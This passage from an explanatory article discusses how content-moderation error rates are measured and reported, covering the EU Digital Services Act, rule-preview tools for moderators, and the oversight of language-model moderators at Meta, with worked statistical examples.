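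In *False Positive Volume* (2025), Meta warns against applying one overall precision rate to every kind of removal. It says it measures precision separately for each type of harm, uses that rate to calculate how many removals of that type were mistakes, and adds up the results. Suppose a platform removes 300 million pieces of spam with 97% precision and 8 million violent posts with 75% precision. Overall precision is about 96%. Applying that rate to the violent posts would give roughly 290,000 mistakes, but the actual number is 2 million.

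### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires some of this reporting. All but the smallest online platforms must publish regular reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year, break those indicators down by EU language, and pay for an independent audit every year. Since early 2026, the reports have followed a common template.

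But platforms can calculate an error rate in several ways. Suppose software removes a million posts, of which 100,000 are mistakes. Of the people whose posts it wrongly removed, 5% appeal, and so do 1% of the others. The platform reverses four in five of the justified appeals and none of the rest:

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 4,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
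| Reversals as a share of appeals | 4,000 of 14,000 | 29% |
| Mistakes in a random sample of removals | About 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

Only the random sample measures how often the software is wrong. The reversal figures depend heavily on who appeals, and a platform could lower both figures by making appeals harder to win.

Small platforms may have very little data to report. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* covers appeals from July to December 2025 by people who had reported a Tumblr post and then challenged Tumblr's decision about it. Of 153 appeals, 144 were invalid, eight failed and one succeeded. One success in nine valid appeals is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to 48%.

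The largest platforms must also file a record of each moderation decision in a public EU database. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci) compared more than 353 million records, filed by eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, with the platforms' own reports. It found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent and that X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. Even a perfect database wouldn't show how often moderation decisions are wrong, because each record gives the platform's reason for a decision, not an independent judgement of whether it was right.

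The audits have a similar limit. The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on each obligation. Because the Act sets no maximum error rate, an auditor can confirm that a platform published its error indicators without establishing that its error rate is acceptable.

In *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (2022), platform law scholar Daphne Keller doubted that enough rules and procedures could make the governance of human behaviour calculable and predictable. The figures so far give her some support, but their most obvious faults can be fixed. Regulators could require a random sample, a stated denominator and a confidence interval, all of which Meta's own method already includes.

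### Previewing the effect of a rule

Moderators can prevent some errors by testing a rule before it takes effect. Many volunteer moderators on Reddit use AutoModerator, a program that applies rules they write, such as removing every comment that contains a certain word. Song, Lee and colleagues surveyed and interviewed these moderators for *ModSandbox* (2023). They found that moderators couldn't estimate a rule's effect in advance and had trouble working out how to fix a bad one.

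The researchers built a tool that runs a draft rule on existing posts. It points out posts the rule probably catches or misses by mistake, and highlights the part of the rule responsible. For example, a moderator who wants to stop threats might ban the word "shot". In a preview of 5,000 old posts, the rule might catch 40, of which 31 are about flu vaccinations. She would see the problem immediately, but on a live forum she might learn of it only from complaints.

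In a user study, the tool helped moderators find likely errors quickly and revise their rules. The study doesn't show whether communities that used it made fewer mistakes months later.

Moderators seem to have this difficulty with other tools too. For *Designing Word Filter Tools for Creator-led Comment Moderation* (2022), Jhaver, Chen and colleagues interviewed 19 online content creators, who struggled to tell what their word filters caught. The researchers' tool shows the comments that each filter catches over time. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), Wang, Yurechko and colleagues had 37 people without programming experience build their own filters by labelling examples, writing rules or instructing a language model. Instructing a language model worked best, but people had trouble refining their filters with all three methods.

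The hospital could test a new instruction about wounds in the same way, by replaying old messages. The physicians should sample both drafts that changed and drafts that didn't, because the instruction could correct 60 replies that missed an urgent problem but also send 300 healthy patients to the clinic. Neither a replay nor a moderation preview can show how people will respond. This matters more in moderation because users deliberately look for ways around a rule, such as adding "breast cancer" to forbidden images.

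### Overseeing language-model moderators

Platforms are now giving language models much of the work that human moderators used to do. Meta said that by June 2026, AI was already doing half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). Meta also says that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

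Meta employees, however, complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that some teams have only half their former staff (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). That autumn, Meta's platforms also restricted the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*).

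Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language. If AI lowers that rate to 8% for English, which makes up 90% of posts, and raises it to 15% for all other languages, the average falls to 8.7%. There would be 13% fewer mistakes overall, even though users who don't write in English would face 50% more. Meta would need to publish its test results by language to rule this out. Its precision figures showed no decline through June 2026, but they are also averages, and they measure removed content rather than wrongly disabled accounts.

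There is some evidence that language models can help human moderators with individual decisions. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content using Large Language Models* (2024), Thomas, Kelley and colleagues at Google compared models' verdicts with human verdicts on 50,000 comments and found the models 90% accurate. When they tried their methods in a live review queue, precision and recall rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The pilot didn't test whether moderators would notice if the model got worse.

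Moderators may find it harder to notice the model's mistakes as it handles more of the queue. Meta has used language models to remove posts from the queue when the models are highly confident that the posts are acceptable. This saves time, but moderators no longer see those posts, so they can't tell which ones the model wrongly cleared. Someone has to read a random sample of the cleared posts. Even if a sample of 3,000 contains no violations, by the rule of three there could still be 1,000 violations in every million cleared posts.

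Automating appeals can hide errors in the same way. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people whom Meta's AI has wrongly banned can often appeal only to more AI. If the second model misreads a post for the same reason as the first, it will reject the appeal, and the share of appeals that succeed will fall even though the bans are no more accurate. To find out whether appeals are failing because the bans are correct or because the models share an error, experts need to grade a random sample of the rejected appeals without seeing either model's decision.
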